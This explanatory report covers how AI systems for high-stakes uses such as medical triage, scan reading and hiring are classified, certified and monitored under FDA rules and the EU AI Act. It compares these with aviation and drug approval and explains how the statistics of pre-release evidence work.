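# Certifying AI systems for high-stakes use and monitoring them after release

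## How safety-critical products are approved and watched

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an authorised assessor, that a product meets stated requirements for a stated use. Governments require it before sale, under various names, for products that can kill people when they fail and that buyers cannot check for themselves. An airline passenger cannot inspect flight-control software, and a patient cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether it will damage her liver. Because testing before sale never catches every problem, the law usually also requires the maker to monitor the product in use, report serious harm, and correct or withdraw the product if it proves unsafe.

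Regulators and legislators are now applying these approval and monitoring processes to AI systems that read medical scans, steer farm machinery, drive cars or rank job applicants. The processes were developed for aircraft, medicines and medical devices, not for software that learns from data, and those three fields approve products in noticeably different ways.

### Aircraft

An aviation regulator approves the design of an aircraft, and separately approves the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases in the process. The manufacturer describes the aircraft and applies. The FAA then fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules the design must meet, and adds special conditions where a novel feature falls outside the existing rules. For each rule, the manufacturer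 writes a plan naming the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance, and the FAA evaluates the plan. Prototype inspections and flight tests follow. The FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate and, after auditing the manufacturer's quality system, approves manufacture by issuing a production certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder of a production certificate can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft without further proof.

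Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe in *ML meets aerospace* how safety engineers list the ways a system can fail, grade each one from catastrophic to no safety effect, and set a failure probability per flight hour that the design must meet.

Certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying an amended one takes three to five, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as an amended type, treating it as a set of minor changes to the previous 737, and finished in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. So even aviation relies partly on comparison with an earlier product, which can hide an important change.

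Regulators can still act on a product after approving it. On 28 November 2025 Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. The problem was discovered after a single flight lost altitude steeply, reportedly injuring 15 people, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Airbus alerted the airlines, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025), and each needed a serviceable control computer before it flew again. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that the fix for newer aircraft took a few hours at most and essentially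 reversed a recent software update. None of this software was AI. The error was corrected quickly because it was obvious to everyone on board, investigators could trace it to a component, and one manufacturer could reach every operator.

### Medicines

Engineers can check much of an aircraft against written rules before it flies, but nobody can predict from a drug's chemistry alone what it will do in the human body. Regulators therefore rely on trials in people, which start with small groups. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to review a developer's plan for these trials, and it can stop or delay a trial that exposes volunteers to unreasonable risk.

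Drug trials are the best-known case of staged approval, in which permission widens as each step produces evidence, and they are an obvious template for AI. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives the usual size of each phase. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find out how much the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients for as long as two years to add safety data and help researchers design the next trial. Phase 3 follows 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to test whether the drug benefits them. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second and 25–30% of those pass the third, so 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that start pass all three.

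Even phase 3 trials enroll far fewer people than will take the drug. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people. Trials also often exclude patients at complex stages of a disease, and they last weeks or months, while patients may take the drug for years, according to FDA slides on drug safety. According to the FDA's *Step 5*, it is impossible to have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval.

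Post-market surveillance means collecting and analysing evidence on a product after its release, and acting on what it shows. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. The agency also searches existing health records and insurance claims under its Sentinel Initiative, which can reveal patterns that no individual doctor suspected. Developers may run phase 4 trials with several thousand more patients. A manufacturer that wants to change a drug's formulation, labelling or dosage strength generally needs the FDA's approval first.

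### Medical devices

Medical devices range from bandages to pacemakers and include software with a medical purpose. One procedure would hardly suit them all, so regulators sort them by risk. They start with the intended use, meaning the purpose, users, population and conditions for which the maker offers the device. Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, call this the most important thing for a developer to settle at the outset, because it determines the device's class and the benefit the maker must demonstrate.

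The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices pose the lowest risk, and most go on sale without prior review. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on comparison with another product. A new type of device starts in Class III whatever its risk, according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a lower class through a "De Novo" request. If a similar low- or moderate-risk device is already on the market, the maker can use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, and must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, an older briefing for the US Congress,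 says this does not usually require clinical data.

Nearly all medical AI in the United States has been authorised through this last route. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, of which 96.2% went through 510(k). There were 331 authorisations in 2025. A comparison is quicker than a fresh demonstration, but a hospital learns from it that the new product resembles the old one, and less about how often either is wrong.

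The FDA defends the 510(k) route in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. It points out that the average submission now exceeds 1,000 pages, that it has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976 (84% of them since 2012), and that companies recall fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year in the two more serious recall categories. For diagnostic software, the recall figure is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a recall requires somebody to notice the fault, and a missed tumour may come to light years later or never.

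In the European Union, the maker instead goes through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product complies with EU law. The maker may carry out the assessment alone for some products, but others require a notified body, a third-party organisation that an EU state has designated to do such assessments. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopts these terms for AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

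### Who does what

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, also defines the two parties closest to the product. The provider is the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its work. For example, a company that sells scan-reading software is a provider, and a hospital that uses the software is a deployer. The provider knows how the system was developed and the deployer sees what happens to the patients, but neither has all the evidence.

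An assessor checks the provider's evidence. The regulator sets or interprets the rules and can order a product off the market. One body sometimes does both jobs. The FDA reviews device applications itself, whereas the EU leaves much of that work to notified bodies. The FAA does some checks itself and delegates others to approved units inside the manufacturers. It maintains that this has never amounted to self-certification.

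After someone is harmed, courts apply product liability and negligence law to decide whether the provider or the deployer owes the injured person money. Insurers take on part of that cost for a premium, so they have a reason to ask for safety evidence independently.

These parties need to share information, and the law requires them to share some of it. A serious incident is an event involving a product that causes, or in some laws could cause, grave harm and must be reported. The AI Act includes death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlike a plane crash, a breach of rights can be reported only after someone recognises that a system has treated a person unlawfully.

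### Counting right and wrong outputs

To measure a system's accuracy, an evaluator needs ground truth, which is the outcome or expert finding that shows whether the system's output is right or wrong. For a cancer detector, it might be a biopsy result. Suppose such a detector screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | 90 (right) | 45 (false alarm) |
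| System clears the person | 10 (missed case) | 855 (right) |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 855 of 900, or 95%. A system can improve one by worsening the other (flagging everybody gives 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity), so a single accuracy figure is not very informative.

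The bottom row is harder to fill in. A hospital will normally follow up the 135 people the system flagged, so it will find the false alarms. It will find the 10 missed cases only if it also examines people the system cleared, or if it waits until those people fall ill and connects the illness with the earlier result.

### What makes AI hard to certify

Aviation's software standards require developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. Developers can also write requirements for a machine-learning model, but its behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written code. Luettig and colleagues conclude that the data replace the detailed requirements, and that a gap remains between what developers specified and what the model does. They give the example of a model that must recognise an object 98% of the time. Even if it does so on its test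 data, the safety engineer still has to show that failures in the other 2% of cases cannot endanger the aircraft, and that the 98% rate will hold on untested inputs. Predicting performance on such inputs is an unsolved research problem.

Performance also depends on the site. A production certificate guards against factories making bad copies of a good design, but even identical copies of software can perform differently in different hospitals. Granlund and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool, trained mostly on one demographic group, that does worse in a more diverse population. Even if sensitivity and specificity hold steady, a system can be much less useful where the disease is rarer. In the table above, 90 of 135 flags are right, about 67%. In a clinic where 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same detector would flag 9 of them along with about 50 healthy people, so only about 15%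 of its flags would be right.

A system's performance can also change at one site over time because of drift, which is a change in the system's inputs or in the link between inputs and outcomes. Drift can make a product fail even if its developer made no mistakes. The FDA glossary of digital health terms lists shifts in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods among the causes of drift.

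According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US medical device law is designed for products that are reviewed at one point in time and then stay largely the same, while makers of AI expect to keep changing theirs. In 2022, Congress authorized predetermined change control plans, which are approved with the product and let its maker carry out specified later changes without a new application. These plans help less when another company makes the change. Many newer products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many separate products are built, and the company that owns the model may alter it on its own schedule.

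Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, adds the problem of open-ended inputs and outputs. Software that reads scans receives a scan and returns a finding, whereas a medical chatbot receives whatever a patient types and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. The intended use is also harder to define, since a conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions to the patient. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of the 1,614 AI devices on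 the FDA's list of authorised devices as of September 2026 used generative AI.

In the discussion paper, which is not binding, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Whether that is a good trade-off, for medical chatbots or any other AI system, depends heavily on two conditions.

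Monitoring is more likely to find errors under two conditions. The first is that the errors can be observed, which requires ground truth to arrive soon enough to act on and in a form that someone can match to the system's output. The second is that the organization using or providing the system bears the cost of its errors, through recalls, damages or lost customers, and so has a reason to look for them. The A320 fault met both conditions. An employer that uses software to reject job applicants may meet neither, because it never sees how the rejected people would have performed, and they bear most of the loss from a wrong rejection.

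## Deciding whether a system needs approval and how strict it should be

The amount of evidence a regulator asks for before sale depends on what the product is for, so the maker's first job is to write down the intended use. Changing the purpose, users, patients or conditions of use can move the same software into a different legal category.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces an example from the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software. A program shows a doctor a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events, estimated from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against that program. If the program instead predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a medical device and oversees it. A doctor who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check the software's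 reasoning.

### The FDA's classes and routes

US regulation begins with whether the software is a medical device. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* divides software into three groups. The first is not a device. The second meets the definition but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The FDA oversees the third. Products in the second group are still legally devices, so the agency could start enforcing the rules against them without a new statute.

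The FDA sorts about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. The class determines the rules the maker must follow and the application it must file. All devices must meet general controls, basic duties such as accurate labelling. Class II devices, which the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* rates as moderate to high risk, must also meet special controls. ISPOR's *Medical Devices and in Vitro Diagnostics* describes these as labelling, performance and testing requirements for a particular type of product. The strictest route is premarket approval of a Class III device. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*.

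The maker of a new AI tool first looks for a predicate, which would usually let it use the 510(k) route. If it finds none and the risk is low enough, it can file a De Novo request. FDA training slides explain that granting the request creates a new device type with its own controls, and that later makers can use the first product as their predicate. The first maker therefore does most of the work of proving that the type can be safe. The controls the FDA writes for that product also become the standard for its competitors, so any weakness in them carries over to every later product of the type.

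### Two ways out of FDA review

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current reading of that law. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a lab result or a clinical guideline.
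- It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes AI that reads scans. It also treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, although the FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

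The fourth condition is hard for machine-learning tools to meet. In one example that Innolitics reproduces, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options to a doctor after a mammogram. The use is not urgent, but the FDA still calls the tool a device because its maker has not adequately disclosed the inputs, has not shown that the training and validation data were independent, and does not tell the doctor which variables influenced the recommendation. A maker could fix all of this by publishing more. Even then, a doctor probably could not check the output of a model that weighs hundreds of variables the way they can check a recommendation line by line against a published guideline.

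The 2026 guidance relaxed the third condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now leave alone software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, because a doctor who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with. The FDA discusses this bias in the guidance, but mainly as a reason to keep urgent uses under oversight.

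Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers cannot use this exemption. It may qualify for the second exemption, under which the FDA does not enforce device rules against low-risk products for general wellness. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, over a feature called "Blood Pressure Insights". It softened that position in January 2026, according to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) gives examples of what the agency now allows. A product may report blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse data if it does not refer to any disease. A wearable may estimate blood glucose to show the effects of diet if the maker specifically warns diabetics against using it.

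According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the sensor must be non-invasive, and its output must pose no safety risk and not substitute for an authorised medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* says the update only partly resolves the lack of clarity about newer products, including wellness chatbots.

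### The FDA's risk matrix for generative AI

Classes I to III apply to whole types of device, but a product that generates text can have several functions with very different risks. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA therefore suggests placing each function of a generative AI product on a grid.

One axis is how independently the function acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department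 with chest pain is high-risk, even though both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A chatbot's wrong answer may have worse consequences for patients than for professionals, because patients are less able to spot it. Because a chatbot can become more directive as a conversation goes on, the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole. It would also count errors of too much caution as well as too little, since a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital does harm too. Arnold & Porter add that the FDA asks whether the risk changes when the user is a general doctor rather than a specialist.

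Lenz compares the matrix with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The two don't match exactly, because the software's independence affects the chance that someone will catch an error before it does harm, but not how often the software makes one. An accurate autonomous prescriber and an inaccurate one would therefore occupy the same square of the matrix. That is reasonable because the matrix is used to decide how much evidence to demand, and the maker has to establish the software's accuracy afterwards.

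According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the matrix, like the rest of the paper, is not binding, and the comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, how much scrutiny each part of the matrix would attract, or how the matrix relates to Classes I to III. A maker can use the matrix to describe a product's risks, but still has to determine the product's class in the usual way.

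### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across sectors. Among the systems that companies may lawfully sell, it sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

The first covers regulated products. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that most AI medical devices are high-risk, because EU device law requires a notified body to assess them. The main exceptions are some devices in the EU's Class I, which their makers certify themselves.

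The second route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. A provider can opt out of this route under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include systems that do not materially influence a decision and systems that only improve the result of earlier human work (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026, *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*). The provider makes this judgment itself, but it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the assessment.

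*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the first route by redefining "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that a product uses solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies under a new Article 6(1b), whatever its purpose.

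Chakraborty and Setty, writing before the amendment, describe an AI module that predicts when the cameras inspecting medical devices on a production line will need maintenance, and they consider it a safety component. Its provider might now call it a quality-control tool, but if a missed warning could let dangerous devices reach patients, Article 6(1b) would probably still make it a safety component. The amendment makes little difference to software that is itself a medical device, because the AI system is then the product.

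The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First set of prohibited practices; duties on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models and for designating notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | All provisions without a date of their own |
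| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

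The European Union's postponement does not cover two important duties for providers of high-risk systems: monitoring the systems after release (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter and these articles are in a different chapter.

The two articles on monitoring and reporting probably have no practical effect yet. Both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, has been postponed. Until December 2027 no system is high-risk under the Act, so providers have nothing to monitor or report under these articles. This reading also fits the amendment's deadline of 2 September 2027 for the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which would be oddly late if providers had already needed such plans for a year.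 But this is an inference from the structure of the text, and a court could disagree. Either way, makers of medical devices have separate monitoring and reporting duties under device law.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then to put off major improvements. The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

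### One chatbot, sold three ways

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a language model that asks people about their symptoms.

The company could sell the chatbot as a source of information on what commonly causes a symptom and when to see a doctor. In the United States, the decision-support exemption would not apply because the users are patients, but the company could probably still sell the chatbot without review. The FDA publishes a list of low-risk software for which it does not enforce device rules, including software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise on when to consult a professional. In the EU, a chatbot that gives only general health information has no medical purpose, so it is neither a medical device nor high-risk, but the company would still have to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. If the chatbot began naming likely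 conditions for a particular user, the company would find it harder to deny a medical purpose.

The company could instead sell the chatbot for triage, to tell users whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor or stay at home. The same FDA list includes software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility. Read literally, this description covers much of what a triage chatbot does. But advice about going to hospital with chest pain is high-risk on the FDA's matrix. The agency has not reconciled the two documents, and it is unclear whether a language model that accepts free text counts as a questionnaire. A careful company would ask the FDA before relying on the list.

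EU law is clearer about triage. Software that guides decisions about an individual's care is a medical device, and it is high-risk because it would normally need assessment by a notified body. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, so the chatbot could be high-risk by both routes. In that case, under the 2026 amendment, the company would follow the assessment procedure in device law. On a literal reading, it would have to comply by the earlier date, December 2027.

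The third version of the chatbot orders medical tests, and whether it is exempt in the US depends on who places the order. The FDA's guidance includes software that gives doctors a prioritised list of tests to consider among its examples of exempt products, provided that it meets all four conditions. A language model would have difficulty meeting the fourth, which requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for each suggestion. If the chatbot places the orders itself, it is no longer just supporting a decision and the exemption does not apply. On the matrix, it would then count as acting under supervision if a doctor approved each order, and as acting autonomously otherwise.

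The company would then look for a predicate, but there are few candidates. The Medical Futurist found no generative AI on the FDA's list of authorised devices, although Innolitics cite one product, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation but a fixed protocol underneath, which may explain why the two sources differ. Without a suitable predicate, the company would need a De Novo request, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk high.

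In the EU, both forms of the test-ordering tool would normally be high-risk. Taylor Wessing lists clinical decision-support software among the products that require assessment by a notified body. A tool that gives doctors a list of suggested tests could therefore reach US hospitals without any review but need third-party assessment in Europe.

### Classifying by claimed or actual use

All these results depend on what the company says it is selling. The information chatbot and the triage chatbot could run on identical code and might give the same reply to the same question from a user with chest pain.

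A maker can lower its product's class just by wording its claims carefully. Before 2026, according to Covington, the FDA regarded blood pressure readings as medical because they are inherently linked to conditions such as hypertension. Now a wearable that reports the same number can be a wellness product if its maker doesn't mention any disease. Someone with untreated hypertension may still take a falsely normal reading as a reason not to see a doctor.

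The FDA says in its discussion paper that adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. That is stricter than its wellness policy, which remains in force. In the EU, a company that turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider must normally give it documentation and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider can avoid this duty with a disclaimer that clearly specifies that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that built a triage tool on a general chatbot with such a disclaimer would take on a provider's duties without the information it needed to fulfil them.

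Classification can also fail when the maker isn't trying to evade it. Off-label use means using a system for something other than its intended purpose, for example when a clinic's receptionist consults an information chatbot to decide which patients can wait. Chatbot users may drift into such use without noticing.

The argument for classifying a system by its actual use is that harm to patients depends on what the system does, not on its label. Classifying by a company's claims also gives the company that describes its product most vaguely an advantage over a competitor that admits to offering triage. Actual use is also easier to discover than it once was, because a company that hosts a chatbot can read a sample of the conversations, subject to privacy law, while a thermometer maker cannot see what people do with its product.

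There are also good reasons to rely on claims. A regulator has to choose a class before a system is sold, when there is no record of use. The intended use also defines what the maker must test, and no trial could cover everything that users might try. If any medical use made a product a medical device, every general-purpose chatbot would become one, along with search engines and perhaps spreadsheets. And a company whose product could be reclassified because of its logs would have a reason to keep fewer of them.

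The European Union adopted a compromise in another part of the 2026 regulation, the ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. A provider breaks that rule if the system is intended to produce such images, or if its design makes them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The same test could work for classification. Before sale, the provider of an information chatbot would check whether ordinary users can easily get triage instructions from it. If they can, the provider would have to block those answers or accept the class that applies to triage. This answers the objection that no record of use exists before sale, and the test would not apply to a spreadsheet that somebody adapts for medical purposes.

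Such testing would still miss uses that nobody foresaw. Regulators could catch some of these by letting a provider keep the lower class only if it regularly reviews a sample of real conversations and reports how many contain instructions about care. A provider that stopped these reviews would lose the lower class, so it would have much less incentive to keep fewer logs.

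## Gathering evidence before release

Once a maker knows which class its product falls into, it has to show that the product works. Suppose the maker of a breast-screening system claims that the system "detects 90% of cancers". Nobody can test that claim as worded, because it leaves open which women the maker screened, how it found out about the cancers the system missed, and whether a radiologist also looked at the images. A testable version might be that, among women attending routine screening, the system, at a fixed alert threshold, flags at least 90% of those found to have breast cancer within two years and raises no more false alarms than a radiologist reading the same images.

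### From a claim to a test

The people in the test should resemble the people the system will be used on. Makers often add cases of disease to a test set because collecting enough cases from a natural sample takes longer. If the added cases are typical, the test can still give a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity, but it will greatly overstate the share of the system's flags that will be correct in ordinary use.

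The test also needs a ground truth that is independent of both the system and the doctors it is compared with. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, counted a woman as having cancer if tissue analysis confirmed it and as healthy if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. Because the researchers waited two years, they could include cancers that everyone had missed at screening. Employers testing a hiring system do not have this kind of follow-up data on the applicants they reject.

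A poor choice of ground truth can make a bad system look accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. It still predicted spending well, so it would have passed a test against spending data. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

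A fair test compares the system with whatever the hospital would otherwise do. In the Danish study, the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 63.7% of cancers, while two radiologists, with a third opinion where they disagreed, caught 73.9%. A system that caught 70% of cancers would do better than one radiologist but worse than the pair.

Developers must not see the test data while building the model, and they should fix the alert threshold and the pass mark before the test. If a developer tries 20 versions on the same test set and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The threshold is easy to overlook, but *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model on 99,492 records from diabetic patients and found that moving the threshold could change the decision for up to 49.1% of them. The model's ability to rank patients by risk also differed widely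 between demographic groups, and a single overall score showed neither problem.

The usual measure of that ability to rank patients is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

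Because performance varies between sites, the test should include hospitals that did not supply the training data. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that had performed well where it was developed. Its AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, and rose to 0.75 after refitting to local data. By contrast, the system tested in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* maintained its performance across all five screening services studied, which supplied 115,973 cases. It caught more cancers than the first human reader but also recalled more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%).

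### Testing people and software together

With most medical AI, a doctor makes the final decision, so patients' care depends on how well the doctor performs when using the software. Several experiments that Sánchez reviews suggest that doctors catch the software's mistakes less often than one would hope, although makers often argue that doctors will catch them.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The effect in a clinic could be smaller, because the experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher rate than in real products, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

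In another, ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, the pair would miss about 3% of all cancers at the unaided sensitivity, but about 6% at the sensitivity measured with the AI. The study was small and its cases were chosen to include many errors, but a safety case that multiplies the two miss rates as if they were independent could underestimate missed cancers by a factor of two.

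The software's strengths may not carry over to its users either. In a randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger, but the trial shows why a high score for the software alone is weak evidence of how well doctors will perform when using it.

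### How many cases are enough

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people in the test who have the disease. For a sensitivity p and a margin of error d on either side, the number needed for 95% confidence is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 percentage points, an evaluator needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 384 women with cancer. If 0.6% of women attending screening have cancer, the evaluator needs to screen about 64,000 women. Halving the margin to 1.5 points quadruples both numbers.

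Real screening data lead to a similar estimate. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, also from Denmark, covered 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers, a rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, a sample with 384 cancers would need about 47,000 screenings.

Measuring the system's sensitivity just as precisely for a subgroup takes a larger study. If a minority makes up a tenth of the women screened and has the same cancer rate, the study needs 640,000 women, unless the evaluator deliberately recruits more from that minority. Because such studies are so large, makers prefer archives of old scans, which contain many known cancers and require no waiting. For common conditions, a new study is practical. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease that needed only 900 people with diabetes to meet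 targets agreed with the FDA in advance.

All these figures assume independent cases. A thousand scans from one scanner, or a thousand photographs of weeds from one field, carry less information than a thousand from different places, because they tend to have the same faults.

### Failures too rare to test for

Even if a system has no severe failures in testing, its true failure rate may be above zero. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

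| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no case of liver failure rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests if none fail, and about 47,000 if one does.

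The third row is a calculation from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars cause deaths at no higher a rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. A fleet of 5,000 would need only three months, but putting that many cars on public roads would in effect be releasing them before the test was finished.

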